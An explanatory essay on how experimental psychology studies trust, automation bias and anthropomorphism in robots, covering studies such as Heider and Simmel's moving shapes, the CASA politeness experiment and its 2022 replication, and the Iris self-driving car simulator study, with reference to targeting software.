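# How experimental psychology studies trust and anthropomorphism in robots, and what it shows about lethal force

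## What psychologists measure when people deal with machines

Human–robot interaction is the study of how people perceive, use and work alongside robots and other machines that act with some independence. It draws on engineering and experimental psychology, and much of it concerns whether a person should accept a machine's recommendation. A driver has to decide this when the satnav suggests a detour. An officer has to decide it when a decision-support system, software that analyses data and recommends actions for a person to approve, marks a building as a target. If the officer accepts a wrong recommendation or rejects a right one, people may die.

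Philosophers and lawyers who write about robots mostly argue about how people ought to behave, but many of their arguments depend on how people do behave. Critics of care robots with soothing voices object that the machines will deceive patients into thinking that someone cares about them. Defenders of targeting software reply to critics that a human will catch its errors. Both claims are predictions about behaviour, which experimenters can test by putting people in front of a machine and recording what they do. An experiment cannot settle whether a comforting illusion wrongs the patient, but it can show whether people catch the software's errors, and if they do not, that defence of the software fails whatever ethical view one holds.

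### The terms

Treating a machine as an agent is easily confused with relying on it more than its accuracy warrants. A person can do either without the other, so the two need separate terms.

*Attribution of agency* means treating a thing as something that perceives, intends and acts for reasons, whether or not it does. An office worker who complains that the printer waits for deadlines before it jams is attributing agency to it, if only half seriously. *Anthropomorphism* is the broader tendency to attribute human characteristics, especially mental ones, to something that is not human, as when the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner thinks it must be miserable under the sofa. Both happen in the observer. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish them from a designer's act of giving a machine a name, a face or a voice. Such features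 make up the machine's *human-likeness*. They encourage anthropomorphism but do not guarantee it, and people also anthropomorphise machines without them.

*Trust* is harder to define, and *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) finds no consensus on what the word means. One of the most common definitions in research on machines comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the older literature on automation. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help one reach one's goals when one is uncertain and vulnerable. A passenger who feels at ease while a car steers itself down a motorway at night has this attitude. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the machine's output, for instance by taking the exit that the satnav proposes.

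Lee and See place several steps between trust and reliance. Beliefs about the machine shape the attitude of trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. In their example, an operator trusts an automated system and means to use it but has no time to switch it on. People can also rely on a machine they hardly trust. A driver who is late for a flight may follow a route she suspects is wrong, because she has no time to check it. *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) describes a laboratory experiment by Salem and colleagues with a robot that behaved erratically. Participants judged the faulty robot less reliable and less trustworthy but still complied with its requests, including some odd ones. So researchers can't reliably infer what an operator will do with forty seconds left from a survey of her trust,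 or infer her trust from a log of her approvals.

Some sociologists, including Wacquez and colleagues, point out that trust between people includes the possibility of betrayal, and that a robot can disappoint its user but cannot betray anyone. On that view, most research on trust in robots has really studied reliance. The objection has some force as a point about the word "trust", but it doesn't change the measurements, which still show a gap between the attitude people report and what they do.

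*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the machine is at the task. Someone who plans tomorrow's picnic by the weather app but ignores its forecast for the week after next is well calibrated. *Overtrust* is trust that exceeds the machine's reliability, as when a driver reads email at the wheel because the car has kept to its lane for a month. Lee and See draw calibration as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below. They also distinguish *resolution*, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. If a system is right 99 times in 100 in open desert and 70 times in 100 in a city, and its operator trusts it about equally in both places, resolution is poor. *Specificity* is whether the person trusts particular functions of the machine or the machine as a whole.

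Without a figure for the machine's accuracy, nobody can tell whether an operator who agrees with the software all day is overtrusting it. Even an operator whose trust is well calibrated may provide no check on the software. Suppose the software is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the operator, working alone, would be right in 80. If she follows the software every time, her trust may be perfectly calibrated and she gets ten more cases right than she would alone, but she catches none of the software's ten errors.

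*Automation bias* is relying on an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Accepting every spellchecker correction without rereading the sentence is a mild example. The bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because no alert came. Aroyo and colleagues instead apply the term to the belief that a technology is more capable than it is, while *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* applies it to deferring to a system when contradictory evidence is available. Deference is easier to test than belief because an experimenter can plant contradictory evidence and see who looks at it.

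The opposite failure is *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting a machine's advice although the evidence favours using it. An example is a commuter who gives up on a navigation app after one bad detour, though it beats his own guesses on most mornings. Lee and See describe a similar failure, which they call disuse, and cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, give the example of drivers who keep hold of the wheel when the automation would drive more safely. A general warning against trusting machines therefore doesn't solve overtrust, since it can push people who were already too sceptical further from the diagonal.

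### Why people see minds in machines, and what kind

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) sets out the best-known theory of when people anthropomorphise and names three causes. The first is the knowledge that comes most readily to mind. People know far more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge by default, and cues such as eyes or a voice make them more likely to do so (Chicago Booth, *Are you looking at me*). The second is the need to understand and predict one's surroundings. Someone who does not know how a machine works can use "it wants the other cable" as a working hypothesis. The third is the need for company, which gives lonely people more reason to see a mind in a device.

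The theory is useful because the three causes can operate separately. A companion robot with large eyes in an isolated widower's flat engages all three. A targeting program without a face or voice has little to offer a lonely person, but if its recommendations are hard to explain, its operators still have a motive to talk about what it "thinks". Removing a machine's face would then remove only some of the reasons to see it as humanlike. In *Social Cognition Unbound*, Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010) argue that seeing an agent as humanlike affects whether people let it influence them, hold it accountable and think it deserves moral care.

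That list mixes things that belong to different kinds of mind, as Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) showed in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. Their online survey presented 13 characters, among them a baby, a dog, a frog, a dead woman, God and Kismet, a robot built for social interaction. A respondent chose one mental capacity out of 18, such as feeling pain or making plans, and judged for every pair of characters which had more of it. The researchers analysed 2,399 completed surveys, looking for capacities that rose and fell together across the characters, and found two clusters. They called the first *experience*: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and other capacities to feel. The second, *agency*, took in self-control, morality, memory, planning and thought. (Agency here is a dimension on which people rate minds, and so narrower than the attribution of agency defined above.)

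According to *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026), people rated the robot moderate in agency and low in experience. They rated it below adult humans on both dimensions, and *Edible agents with perceptible minds* describes the gap as especially large for experience. Later ratings of AI were similar. Banks and Li asked passers-by at fairs, shops and a museum about AI in general and got averages of 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience on a scale from 1 to 7. After talking with an AI companion for fifteen minutes, people gave that companion similar ratings, 3.92 for agency and 2.29 for experience.

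The two dimensions matter for ethics because they correlated with different moral judgements. When Gray and colleagues asked which of two characters deserved more punishment for causing a death, the answers correlated more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). When they asked which character it would be more painful to harm, the answers correlated more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). People might therefore blame a machine with moderate agency and little experience without feeling much sympathy for it.

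I would be wrong to treat that as a law of psychology.

The correlations run across only 13 characters, including God and a dead woman, and respondents met Kismet only through a picture and a short text that called it "sociable". Several capacities also don't fit clearly into one dimension. Consciousness correlated almost equally with experience and agency, and Banks and Li note that later researchers have argued for three dimensions. A pattern across characters also need not hold across the people judging them. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases of harm involving AI. Those who credited everyday AI systems with more agency assigned only slightly more fault to the AI in the case (a correlation of 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero).

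### How the experiments work

The basic tool is random assignment, in which chance decides who meets which version of a machine, so that the groups differ systematically in nothing else. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, showed people twelve seconds of film of a robot called Kaspar. One group saw its humanlike face and the other saw the wiring at its back. On a five-point scale, seeing the face raised ratings of the robot's capacity to feel from 1.30 to 1.71 and left ratings of its agency about the same. It also made people more uneasy. A survey of robot owners could not have isolated the effect of the face, because people who buy robots with faces may differ from people who do not.

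A more elaborate design separates the effect of what a machine does from the effect of what people believe it is. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which people played a repeated cooperation game with a human or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost that advantage when players learned that they were bots.

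Many robots that psychologists would like to test do not exist yet or do not work well enough, so some experiments use the *Wizard of Oz* method, in which a hidden person controls the robot while participants believe it is autonomous. The operator may understand more than any machine would, or may make mistakes that nobody records. Riek (2012) reviewed 54 such experiments with robots and found that 3.7 per cent reported measuring the operator's errors. Aroyo and colleagues add that the method can lead participants to credit robots with too much ability. A Wizard of Oz study can show how people treat a robot controlled by a hidden human, but not whether they would be right to treat an autonomous robot the same way.

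Researchers usually use a questionnaire to measure what people think of a robot. *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety of robots* (Bartneck, Croft and Kulic, 2009) sets out the Godspeed series, which has five scales, one for each concept in the title. For each item, people rate the robot from one to five between two opposites, such as machinelike and humanlike, or ignorant and knowledgeable. Bartneck and colleagues wanted a standard measure because engineers kept inventing their own questionnaires and nobody could compare the results.

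The Godspeed scale is a rough measure. HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) gives it 23 per cent on a checklist of good practice in building scales, partly because the original paper did not test its validity. The anthropomorphism and animacy scales both include the pair "artificial" and "lifelike", so their scores are not independent. According to *How Can I Assist You Today* (2024), Bartneck reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found the scales consistent except for perceived safety. Researchers still use and adjust them. *Age-Related Differences in the Perception of Eye-Gaze from a Social Robot* (2026) used an anthropomorphism scale altered to suit the study, which makes its scores harder to compare with those from other studies.

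Behavioural measures record what people do instead of asking for their opinions. In a common design, the participant answers a question, sees the machine's answer, and may then revise. The experimenter counts how often people switch when the two answers differ. Aroyo and colleagues cite work by Gaudiello and colleagues in which people changed their answers to fit a robot's suggestions. A high switching rate shows only that people rely on the machine. To find overtrust, the experimenter must also know when the machine was wrong, and compare how often people switched to its wrong answers with how often they switched to its correct ones. Despite their work on questionnaires, Bartneck and colleagues considered observed behaviour more reliable evidence, though it is slower to collect and misses states that people do not act out.

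### Standing weaknesses

Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra (2023), in *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?*, reviewed 827 studies from the field's leading conference and found that participants came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Psychology in general has relied heavily on undergraduates. A student who has never used a system may trust it more or less than an officer with years of training on it, because officers learn a machine's faults in training but also get into the habit of using it.

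Participants may also guess what the experimenter wants and respond accordingly. Bartneck and colleagues warn that people may adjust their answers towards what seems socially acceptable. In Gray and Wegner's study of Kaspar, the experimenters knew which film each person was watching and could have given cues unintentionally. Behavioural measures reduce the problem but do not remove it, since a participant may follow a robot simply because they assume the experiment requires it.

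Wacquez and colleagues complain that much research on trust in robots uses tightly scripted scenes, often in online videos. A participant who accepts a bad recommendation in such a study harms nobody. Real danger might make people check more carefully, or it might take away the time they need to check, so a laboratory error rate could be higher or lower than the rate in the field. Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable. If people catch fewer errors when the machine answers first, the order of the answers is a plausible cause, even if the exact number of errors would change in a command post.

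## Seeing purpose in moving shapes and being polite to computers

People see intentions even in things that have no face, voice or name. Heider and Simmel (1944) demonstrated this in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* with a film of about two and a half minutes. They made it by moving cardboard cut-outs of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc bit by bit across a lit glass plate and photographing each position. The only other object in the film was a rectangle with a section that opened and closed like a door.

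In the film, the large triangle repeatedly moves up to the small one until they touch, and the small one moves away. The disc enters the rectangle and the large triangle follows it in. Whenever the triangle comes near, the disc moves to another corner. Eventually the small triangle and the disc leave the picture, and the large triangle hits the walls of the rectangle until they break. Heider and Simmel used words such as "fight" and "chase" in their own summary because they thought a purely geometrical one would be too hard to follow.

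They showed the film twice to each of three groups of undergraduate women. They asked the 34 women in the first group to write down what happened in it. Thirty-three described living beings, mostly people but birds in two cases. The other woman wrote about solid triangles and rectangles, though she eventually called the large triangle "he". Nineteen of the women told a connected story, typically about two men fighting over a woman.

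Heider and Simmel told the second group, of 36 women, to treat the movements as the actions of persons and to answer ten questions about them. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the house out of fear or for shelter. Because the women had been told to see persons, their answers show only how closely they agreed about what the persons were like.

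The third group, of 44, watched the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories had much less in common. One was about a prisoner escaping execution, another about a couple quarrelling over their child. Reversing the film kept the shapes but changed the order of events, which strongly affected what viewers saw. If one triangle reaches another and the second then moves off, viewers see the first hit the second, but in reverse they see the second hit the first. Context also mattered. Nobody thought the door pushed the triangles, because it never moved on its own. Heider and Simmel compare this to seeing two animals run through long grass, where a dog behind a rabbit is seen as chasing it, but a small rabbit behind a big one is seen as following.

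So motion alone can prompt people to talk about intentions, and features of the motion affect what they say. The experiment doesn't show that anyone thought a triangle had a mind, because nobody asked them. One student called the small triangle and the disc lovers in a two-dimensional world and apologised for not catching their exact conversation, but is unlikely to have meant this literally. Asking people to write down what happens in a film also invites them to tell a story. According to *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, many later researchers kept using the original film, so much of the later evidence is based on one set of movements.

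### The politeness experiment

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and colleagues at Stanford University studied how people treat machines as well as how they describe them. They took a known rule of behaviour between people, replaced one of the people with a computer, and tested whether the rule still held. Nass (1992) presented early results in a talk, *Computers Are Social Actors*, whose title became the name of the research programme, usually shortened to CASA.

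The best-known experiment tested whether people are kinder about a computer when that same computer asks for their opinion. Reeves and Nass (1996) explain the rule of politeness behind it with the example of a phone call. If an author rings to ask how you liked their book, you will probably be kinder about it than if somebody else rings.

The experiment on politeness to computers, as described in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023), involved 30 Stanford students who used computers every day. A computer presented each student with 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, then gave a 12-question test. It told every student that the same eight answers were correct, and praised its own teaching as it went through them. The student then rated the sessions on adjectives such as "helpful", "competent" and "warm".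 Ten students gave their ratings on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper.

Students who answered on the same computer gave it an average of 5.6 on the combined index, against 4.5 from those who had moved to the other computer. The gap works out to about 1.6 standard deviations from the reported statistics, which is very large for a study of politeness. Ratings on the same computer also varied less from student to student, which the researchers took as a sign that students were telling white lies. Very little about the computer suggested a person. It had no face or voice, and its text referred to it as "this computer", never "I".

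People also treated computers socially in other experiments in the series. Nass, Moon and Green (1997) found that people credited a computer with more knowledge of technology than of romance when it had a male voice, and the reverse when it had a female voice. Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, used minimal cues to give computers a "personality" and reported that 48 participants responded to it as they would to a similar human personality. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), people also favoured computers on their own team. People behaved in these ways while denying that a computer deserved social treatment.

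That denial is central to the researchers' explanation. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) summarises it as *mindlessness*: a social cue triggers a social routine, and the person follows it without deciding to and without believing anything in particular about the machine. Nass still called the effect anthropomorphism in his 1992 talk, but he and Reeves later rejected that word because they took anthropomorphism to be a conscious belief, which takes effort and fades when people are tired.

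Reeves and Nass argued that people are polite to computers because human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially, and have had no time to adapt to computers. If so, thirty years of using computers should make no difference to this politeness. Another explanation is that politeness to a computer is a habit carried over from dealing with people, which they could lose as they get used to computers.

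The experiment also had no human tutor. It compared one computer with another, so it could show that people were kinder to the computer that asked, but not whether they were as kind as they would have been to a person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) made that comparison with interviewers, and found that participants made more effort to appease and engage an interviewer they thought was human than one they thought was a computer.

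### The replication

Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The script, the self-praise and the avoidance of "I" were the same, but Heyselaar dropped the paper questionnaire. The 74 people who rated the computer on the computer itself and the 58 who moved next door to rate it both gave it an average of 5.7. The first group's answers were also no more uniform than the second group's.

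The new sample was big enough to have a good chance of finding an effect a third the size of the original one. The original experiment had only ten people per group, and when small experiments produce huge effects, repetitions often find smaller ones. The simplest explanation is that the original result overstated the effect.

Heyselaar prefers a different explanation, that the effect was real but depended on novelty. The Stanford students knew computers mainly from email and word processing, and a computer that commented on their performance was new to them. To support this, Heyselaar cites studies that found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, and others that found none to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. This sorting looks rather convenient, because it is not obvious that a chatbot was already familiar in 2003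 when a talking navigation system was still novel two years later. Heyselaar also did not measure how novel the participants found the technology.

Heyselaar also raises a third possibility, that people now assume all computers are connected. If participants thought the first computer had access to what they typed on the second, they may have been polite in both rooms. Both new averages are closer to the original polite score of 5.6 than to the franker 4.5. But Dutch students in 2022 answering a quiz about American culture may differ in many ways from Stanford students of the early 1990s, so I wouldn't put much weight on that comparison.

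Whichever reading is right, Reeves and Nass's strongest claim, that all people automatically respond socially to media, is wrong, though weaker versions may be right. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) examined how much people feel they caused an action themselves after telling a computer to do it, and found that their unreflective feelings fitted the older theory. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* proposes that researchers now ask which configurations of a computer make people treat it socially.

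### How people treat machines compared with people

The best overall evidence comes from Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*. They pooled 146 studies in which people dealt either with another person or with a machine that did the same job equally well. "Machine" here covers robots, chatbots and virtual characters, including some that a hidden human controlled. They report each difference as Hedges' g, in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A minus sign means that people showed less of the measured response to the machine than to the person. The last column, I², estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance.

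| Response | Pooled difference (g) | 95% interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributing agency to the partner | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 95% |
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 22% |
| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 82% |
| Judging the partner competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 78% |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 0% |
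| Liking the partner | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 88% |
| Trust as an attitude | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 77% |
| Trust in behaviour, including reliance | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 61% |

People shared less with machines than with other people, felt less guilt towards them and attributed less agency to them, but relied on them about as much. This is hard to reconcile with any theory that people rely on a machine because they see it as somebody. Since the machines in these studies performed as well as the humans, relying on them equally was reasonable and isn't evidence of overtrust.

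The averages for attributed agency and for liking combine studies with very different results. The gap in agency between humans and machines was 1.25 standard deviations in four studies where people met their partner face to face. In seven studies where they communicated through a computer, it was 0.37 and may have been zero. People liked machines less than humans when the two looked different (a gap of 0.54) but hardly less when they looked alike (0.06). The gap in responsibility was 0.63 when people imagined an encounter and 0.19 when they had a real one, though only three studies used real encounters.

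The table measures the gap between how people respond to machines and how they respond to other people, so people can still be quite kind to machines when the gap is large. Zhou and colleagues mention experiments with a ball-tossing game in which players made up for the exclusion of a computer-controlled player, though less than they would have for a human. The search ended in February 2024 and found no eligible studies of generative AI, so the figures describe an earlier generation of machines than today's chatbots.

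### Belief, prediction or make-believe

These findings don't settle why someone thanks a robot. She may believe that it has a mind, or she may be following a social routine without thinking, as Nass and Reeves suggest. There are at least two other possible explanations.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people predict how things will behave by taking one of three stances. In the physical stance, they use the laws of physics, as a chemist does to predict how molecules behave. In the design stance, they rely on what a thing is designed to do, as a driver does when she expects the brake to slow the car. In the *intentional stance*, they treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. A warehouse worker who thinks that a robot "wants" the shelf behind her will step out of its way in time, whether or not it wants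 anything.

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues in Agnieszka Wykowska's group in Genoa tried to measure this. They showed 106 Italians 34 short photo stories about iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. For each story, participants moved a slider between a mechanical explanation (say, that the robot was calibrating itself) and a mental one (that it was curious), with 0 meaning fully mechanical and 100 fully mental. The average score was 40.73, and averages for individual stories ranged from 10 to 78. Of the 89 participants who had no experience with robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations overall and 27 towards mental ones.

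Marchesi and colleagues point out that the average is significantly above zero, but one or two mental explanations per person would be enough to produce that result. The range across stories is more informative, because the robot stayed the same and only the situation changed. As its designers acknowledge, the questionnaire can't distinguish a person who believes that iCub is curious from one who merely finds it handy to talk that way, because both will put the slider in the same place. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, revised the test to measure differences between people more reliably, but participants still judge which description is more plausible.

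Clark and Fischer (2022) argue in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* that people are knowingly playing along. On their account, a robot works like a puppet or a statue. Michelangelo's *David* is a block of marble that depicts a young man about to fight Goliath, and visitors to Florence easily keep the marble and the man apart. In the same way, a person who kicks a ball to a humanoid robot sees a machine, takes it as a depiction of a character, and plays with the character.

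Much of Clark and Fischer's evidence is about how quickly people start and stop treating a robot as a social partner. In one recorded conversation, a robot says "Cheers!" in English to three Danes. One of them lifts her glass and answers, although the robot has no arms, and a moment later she turns to her friend and talks in Danish as if the robot weren't there. Owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, wrote online about its moods and their love for it, yet 75 per cent of their posts also used words like "battery" or "computer". Other people don't treat robots socially at all. About half of the visitors who typed messages to a robot receptionist greeted it first, and the rest went straight to their question. Clark and Fischer argue that a response can't be automatic if so many people don't give it.

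Clark and Fischer also cite a study by Kahn and colleagues in which 90 children and teenagers, aged 9 to 15, spent 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60 per cent said that it had feelings and 89 per cent said that a person could sell it, so at least about half must have said both. Clark and Fischer's explanation is that the children attributed feelings to the character and thought of the machine as the thing that could be sold. But people sell puppies while believing that puppies have real feelings. The children's answers would also make sense if they sincerely thought of Robovie as something like a pet.

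Defenders of the mindless account also have a decent reply. People can choose to greet a robot, but the politeness experiment measured a subtler behavior, which participants in this line of research denied doing. People playing make-believe normally know they are playing. It is also hard to say what character a text-only tutor that calls itself "this computer" is supposed to depict. However, the politeness effect did not turn up again in 2022, which weakens this reply.

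### What would tell them apart

One test is to give people a second task that occupies their minds while they deal with the machine. If Reeves and Nass are right, automatic responses should survive this, while deliberate anthropomorphism, and probably imaginative play, should weaken. University of Florida's *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users’ Social Response to Emerging Technologies* describes earlier research as mixed on whether thoughtful or mindless anthropomorphism drives social responses.

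Whether people take the intentional stance towards a robot should depend on whether it helps them predict what the robot will do. Suppose an experimenter teaches people a simple mechanical rule that predicts a robot's movements better than guessing at its wishes does. People who talked about wishes only to predict the robot should stop doing so, and people who believed it had wishes should be slower to stop. *Repetitive Robot Behavior Impacts Perception of Intentionality and Gaze-Related Attentional Orienting* comes close to this kind of test by studying repetitive behaviour in iCub. It combines the questionnaire with a measure of how people's attention follows the robot's gaze, which is harder to fake than an answer on a slider.

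Testing whether people will be kind to a robot when it costs them money should distinguish belief from make-believe. Theatregoers may cry over a death on stage, but they don't call an ambulance. If people give up real money to spare a robot, in private and after being reminded how it works, they are probably not just pretending. The lower sharing in Zhou and colleagues' analysis suggests that most people don't fully believe a machine can benefit from their generosity. It can't rule out that some do, or that many half believe it. When Kahn and colleagues asked whether Robovie was alive, 14 per cent said yes, 48 per cent said no, and 38 per cent wouldn't commit themselves.

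The answer matters for whether social robots are deceptive, because deceiving someone normally means giving them a false belief. If an owner sincerely thinks that her robot suffers when she leaves the room, the company that designed its whimper has given her a false belief. If she is playing along, the robot deceives her about its feelings no more than a puppet would, though the company can still deceive her about the machine, for instance by hiding that an employee is operating it. If she is using the intentional stance, it matters whether the robot's cues help her predict what it will do. She can predict from its glance towards a cup that it is about to pick the cup up, but a hurt look when she cancels her subscription doesn't help her predict its behaviour.

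The mindless account is the most troublesome for designers who hope to answer the charge with a label saying "this is a machine", because the Stanford students already knew that. If their politeness was automatic, a company could use such politeness to influence customers who believed nothing false, and a correct label wouldn't protect them. Designers also can't assume that every user can play along knowingly. Clark and Fischer report that children understand by the age of four that films show fictional worlds but don't tell such worlds apart as adults do until seven or later. What children of each age understand about robots is still an open question.

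## A talking car and whether human-likeness raises trust

Drivers who distrust a self-driving car get little benefit from it, so manufacturers want to know whether a name and a voice make people trust it more. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) tested this with 100 people in a driving simulator. General Motors partly funded the study.

Each participant was randomly assigned one of three cars. The first was an ordinary car that they drove themselves. The second could control its own steering and speed, and the experimenter read out a script that explained these features and suggested when to use them. The third was the same self-driving car, but it had a name, Iris, and a female gender, and recordings of a human voice replaced the experimenter, using nearly the same script.

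After a drive of about six minutes, participants rated how much they trusted the car, including how safe they would feel owning it and how willing they were to give up control to it. Towards the end of a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit all but one of them, who was in the ordinary car. The crash was clearly the other driver's fault and practically unavoidable. The researchers compared each participant's heart rate just after the crash with an earlier baseline, and 42 students watched videos of the participants and rated how startled they looked. The researchers treated a smaller rise in heart rate and a weaker startle as signs of trust.

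Every row of the table except the first uses standardised scores, where zero is the average of all participants. The last column (d) gives differences in standard deviations.

| Measure | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Iris | Iris compared with the plain self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed mind (0 to 10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 | Higher (d = 0.65) |
| Self-reported trust | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 | No significant difference (p = 0.14) |
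| Calmness in the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 | Higher (d = 0.68) |
| Liking | −0.49 | 0.18 | 0.30 | No significant difference (p = 0.55) |
| Blame after the crash | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 | Lower (d = 0.44) |

The paper's main result is that people trusted Iris 0.48 standard deviations more than the plain self-driving car. The trust score combines eight questionnaire answers with the two measures of calmness. Calmness makes up a fifth of the score but accounts for nearly half of the gap. Waytz wrote in Slate that the more humanlike the car was, the more people trusted it and enjoyed the drive. But the differences in trust and enjoyment ratings between the two self-driving cars were not statistically significant.

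People's reported trust also didn't match how their bodies reacted. They reported much more trust in the plain self-driving car than in the ordinary one, but were no calmer when it crashed. Adding the voice made them calmer but didn't clearly change their reported trust. Heart rate may reflect trust that people don't report, but a friendly voice may also soothe a passenger who has no particular opinion of the car's driving. The measure closest to reliance was how long people looked away from the road, which was about the same for Iris (2.7 per cent of the time) and the plain self-driving car (2.8 per cent). People looked away so little in either car that this measure could hardly have shown a difference.

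Participants blamed both self-driving cars more than the ordinary car, but they blamed Iris less than the plain self-driving car. Waytz and colleagues explain the difference by comparison with human drivers. If someone hits a driver you consider competent, you are less likely to think that driver was at fault. The blame score also covered the car's designers and the company that made it, so a voice might make people more lenient towards a manufacturer. The other driver caused every crash, so the experiment can't show whether people would also blame Iris less for a crash that Iris caused. Wider research on blaming robots covers accidents that are the machine's fault.

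### From a voice to a mind to trust

Waytz and colleagues propose that giving a car a name and a voice leads people to attribute a mind to it. People expect a machine that can think and sense its surroundings to do its job better than a mindless one, so they trust it more. This trust is confidence in the machine's competence, not its kindness, so on their account even a "warbot" should seem more lethal if it appears able to think and plan.

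The name and voice raised the score for attributed mind, but that score came from four questions about how smart the car was and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate events and plan a route. Those are most of the things a self-driving car has to do well, so someone who thought Iris was a good driver would give her high marks even without believing she had a mind. The data therefore don't clearly separate the first step, from voice to mind, from the second, from mind to expected competence.

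A statistical analysis found that how much of a mind participants attributed to the car accounted for part of the link between the type of car and trust. But the analysis put all three cars on one scale, with the ordinary car at the bottom. An ordinary car can't plan a route, and few people would let it drive itself, so the contrast between ordinary and self-driving cars could produce much of this result even if the voice had no effect.

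Later studies give reason to doubt that people always trust a machine more when they attribute more mind to it. In *Too much is as bad as too little* (2025), 84 people interacted with an automated vehicle that had a name, expressed emotion, or both. They attributed more capacity for feeling to the vehicle with both features than to either of the others, but they considered it less useful than either, and their behaviour showed less trust in it than in the vehicle that only expressed emotion. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) distinguish attributing experience to a chatbot from attributing intelligence to it. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, the two predicted trust in the chatbot's advice differently, a difference that a single score for "mind" can hide.

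The step from expected competence to trust has better support. *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people watched videos of a robot playing a shell game against a human. People trusted the robot more when it played more competently, partly because they perceived it as more competent. Making the robot more human-like did not change this effect, but the more and less human-like robots looked identical, so the difference in human-likeness may have been too small to matter.

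People may also trust a human-like machine because they like it. *Talking body*, a study of bodies and voices in artificial agents, cites research on personal assistants in which human-likeness raised trust only indirectly, by making the assistants more attractive as company or as help with a task.

### What a voice adds besides a mind

The driving experiment deals with some rival explanations. The experimenter read nearly the same script to people in the plain self-driving car, so Iris's passengers did not simply get more information. They also did not like their car significantly more than people in the plain car liked theirs, which counts against pleasantness as the whole explanation. However, the questions about liking covered driving and owning the car, not the voice.

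But the experiment changed the car's name, gender and voice together, and also changed who was speaking, from an experimenter to the car itself, so it can't show which of these mattered. A voice can also affect trust in ways that have little to do with whether the car seems to have a mind. For example, University of Michigan's *Sound familiar?* (2025) reports that people trusted an automated vehicle more when its voice matched their own, particularly in gender.

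In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) tested human-likeness separately from useful information. They asked 98 students to identify the type and heading of ships through a simulated submarine periscope, with advice from a program called SAM. SAM was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. Some students saw a humanoid robot on the screen and others saw a camera lens. Online workers had judged the robot's face the most competent and trustworthy-looking of ten.

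SAM also spoke in one of three voices. One was a monotone, and another rose and fell at random. The third rose, as if asking a question, on the parts of the advice that were wrong and fell on the parts that were right. Students rated both varied voices as more human-like than the monotone, but only those who heard the third voice trusted SAM more, were more confident when they accepted its advice, and were better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. The robot's face had no detectable effect on trust, confidence, or how well students judged the advice.

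All versions of SAM had a name and a human voice, so the experiment didn't repeat the comparison between Iris and the plain car. SAM's informative voice was also unrealistically good because it identified every error. A real program that could detect all its errors could give a different answer instead. Still, the experiment shows that two voices that both seem human-like can differ greatly in how well they help people judge a machine's advice.

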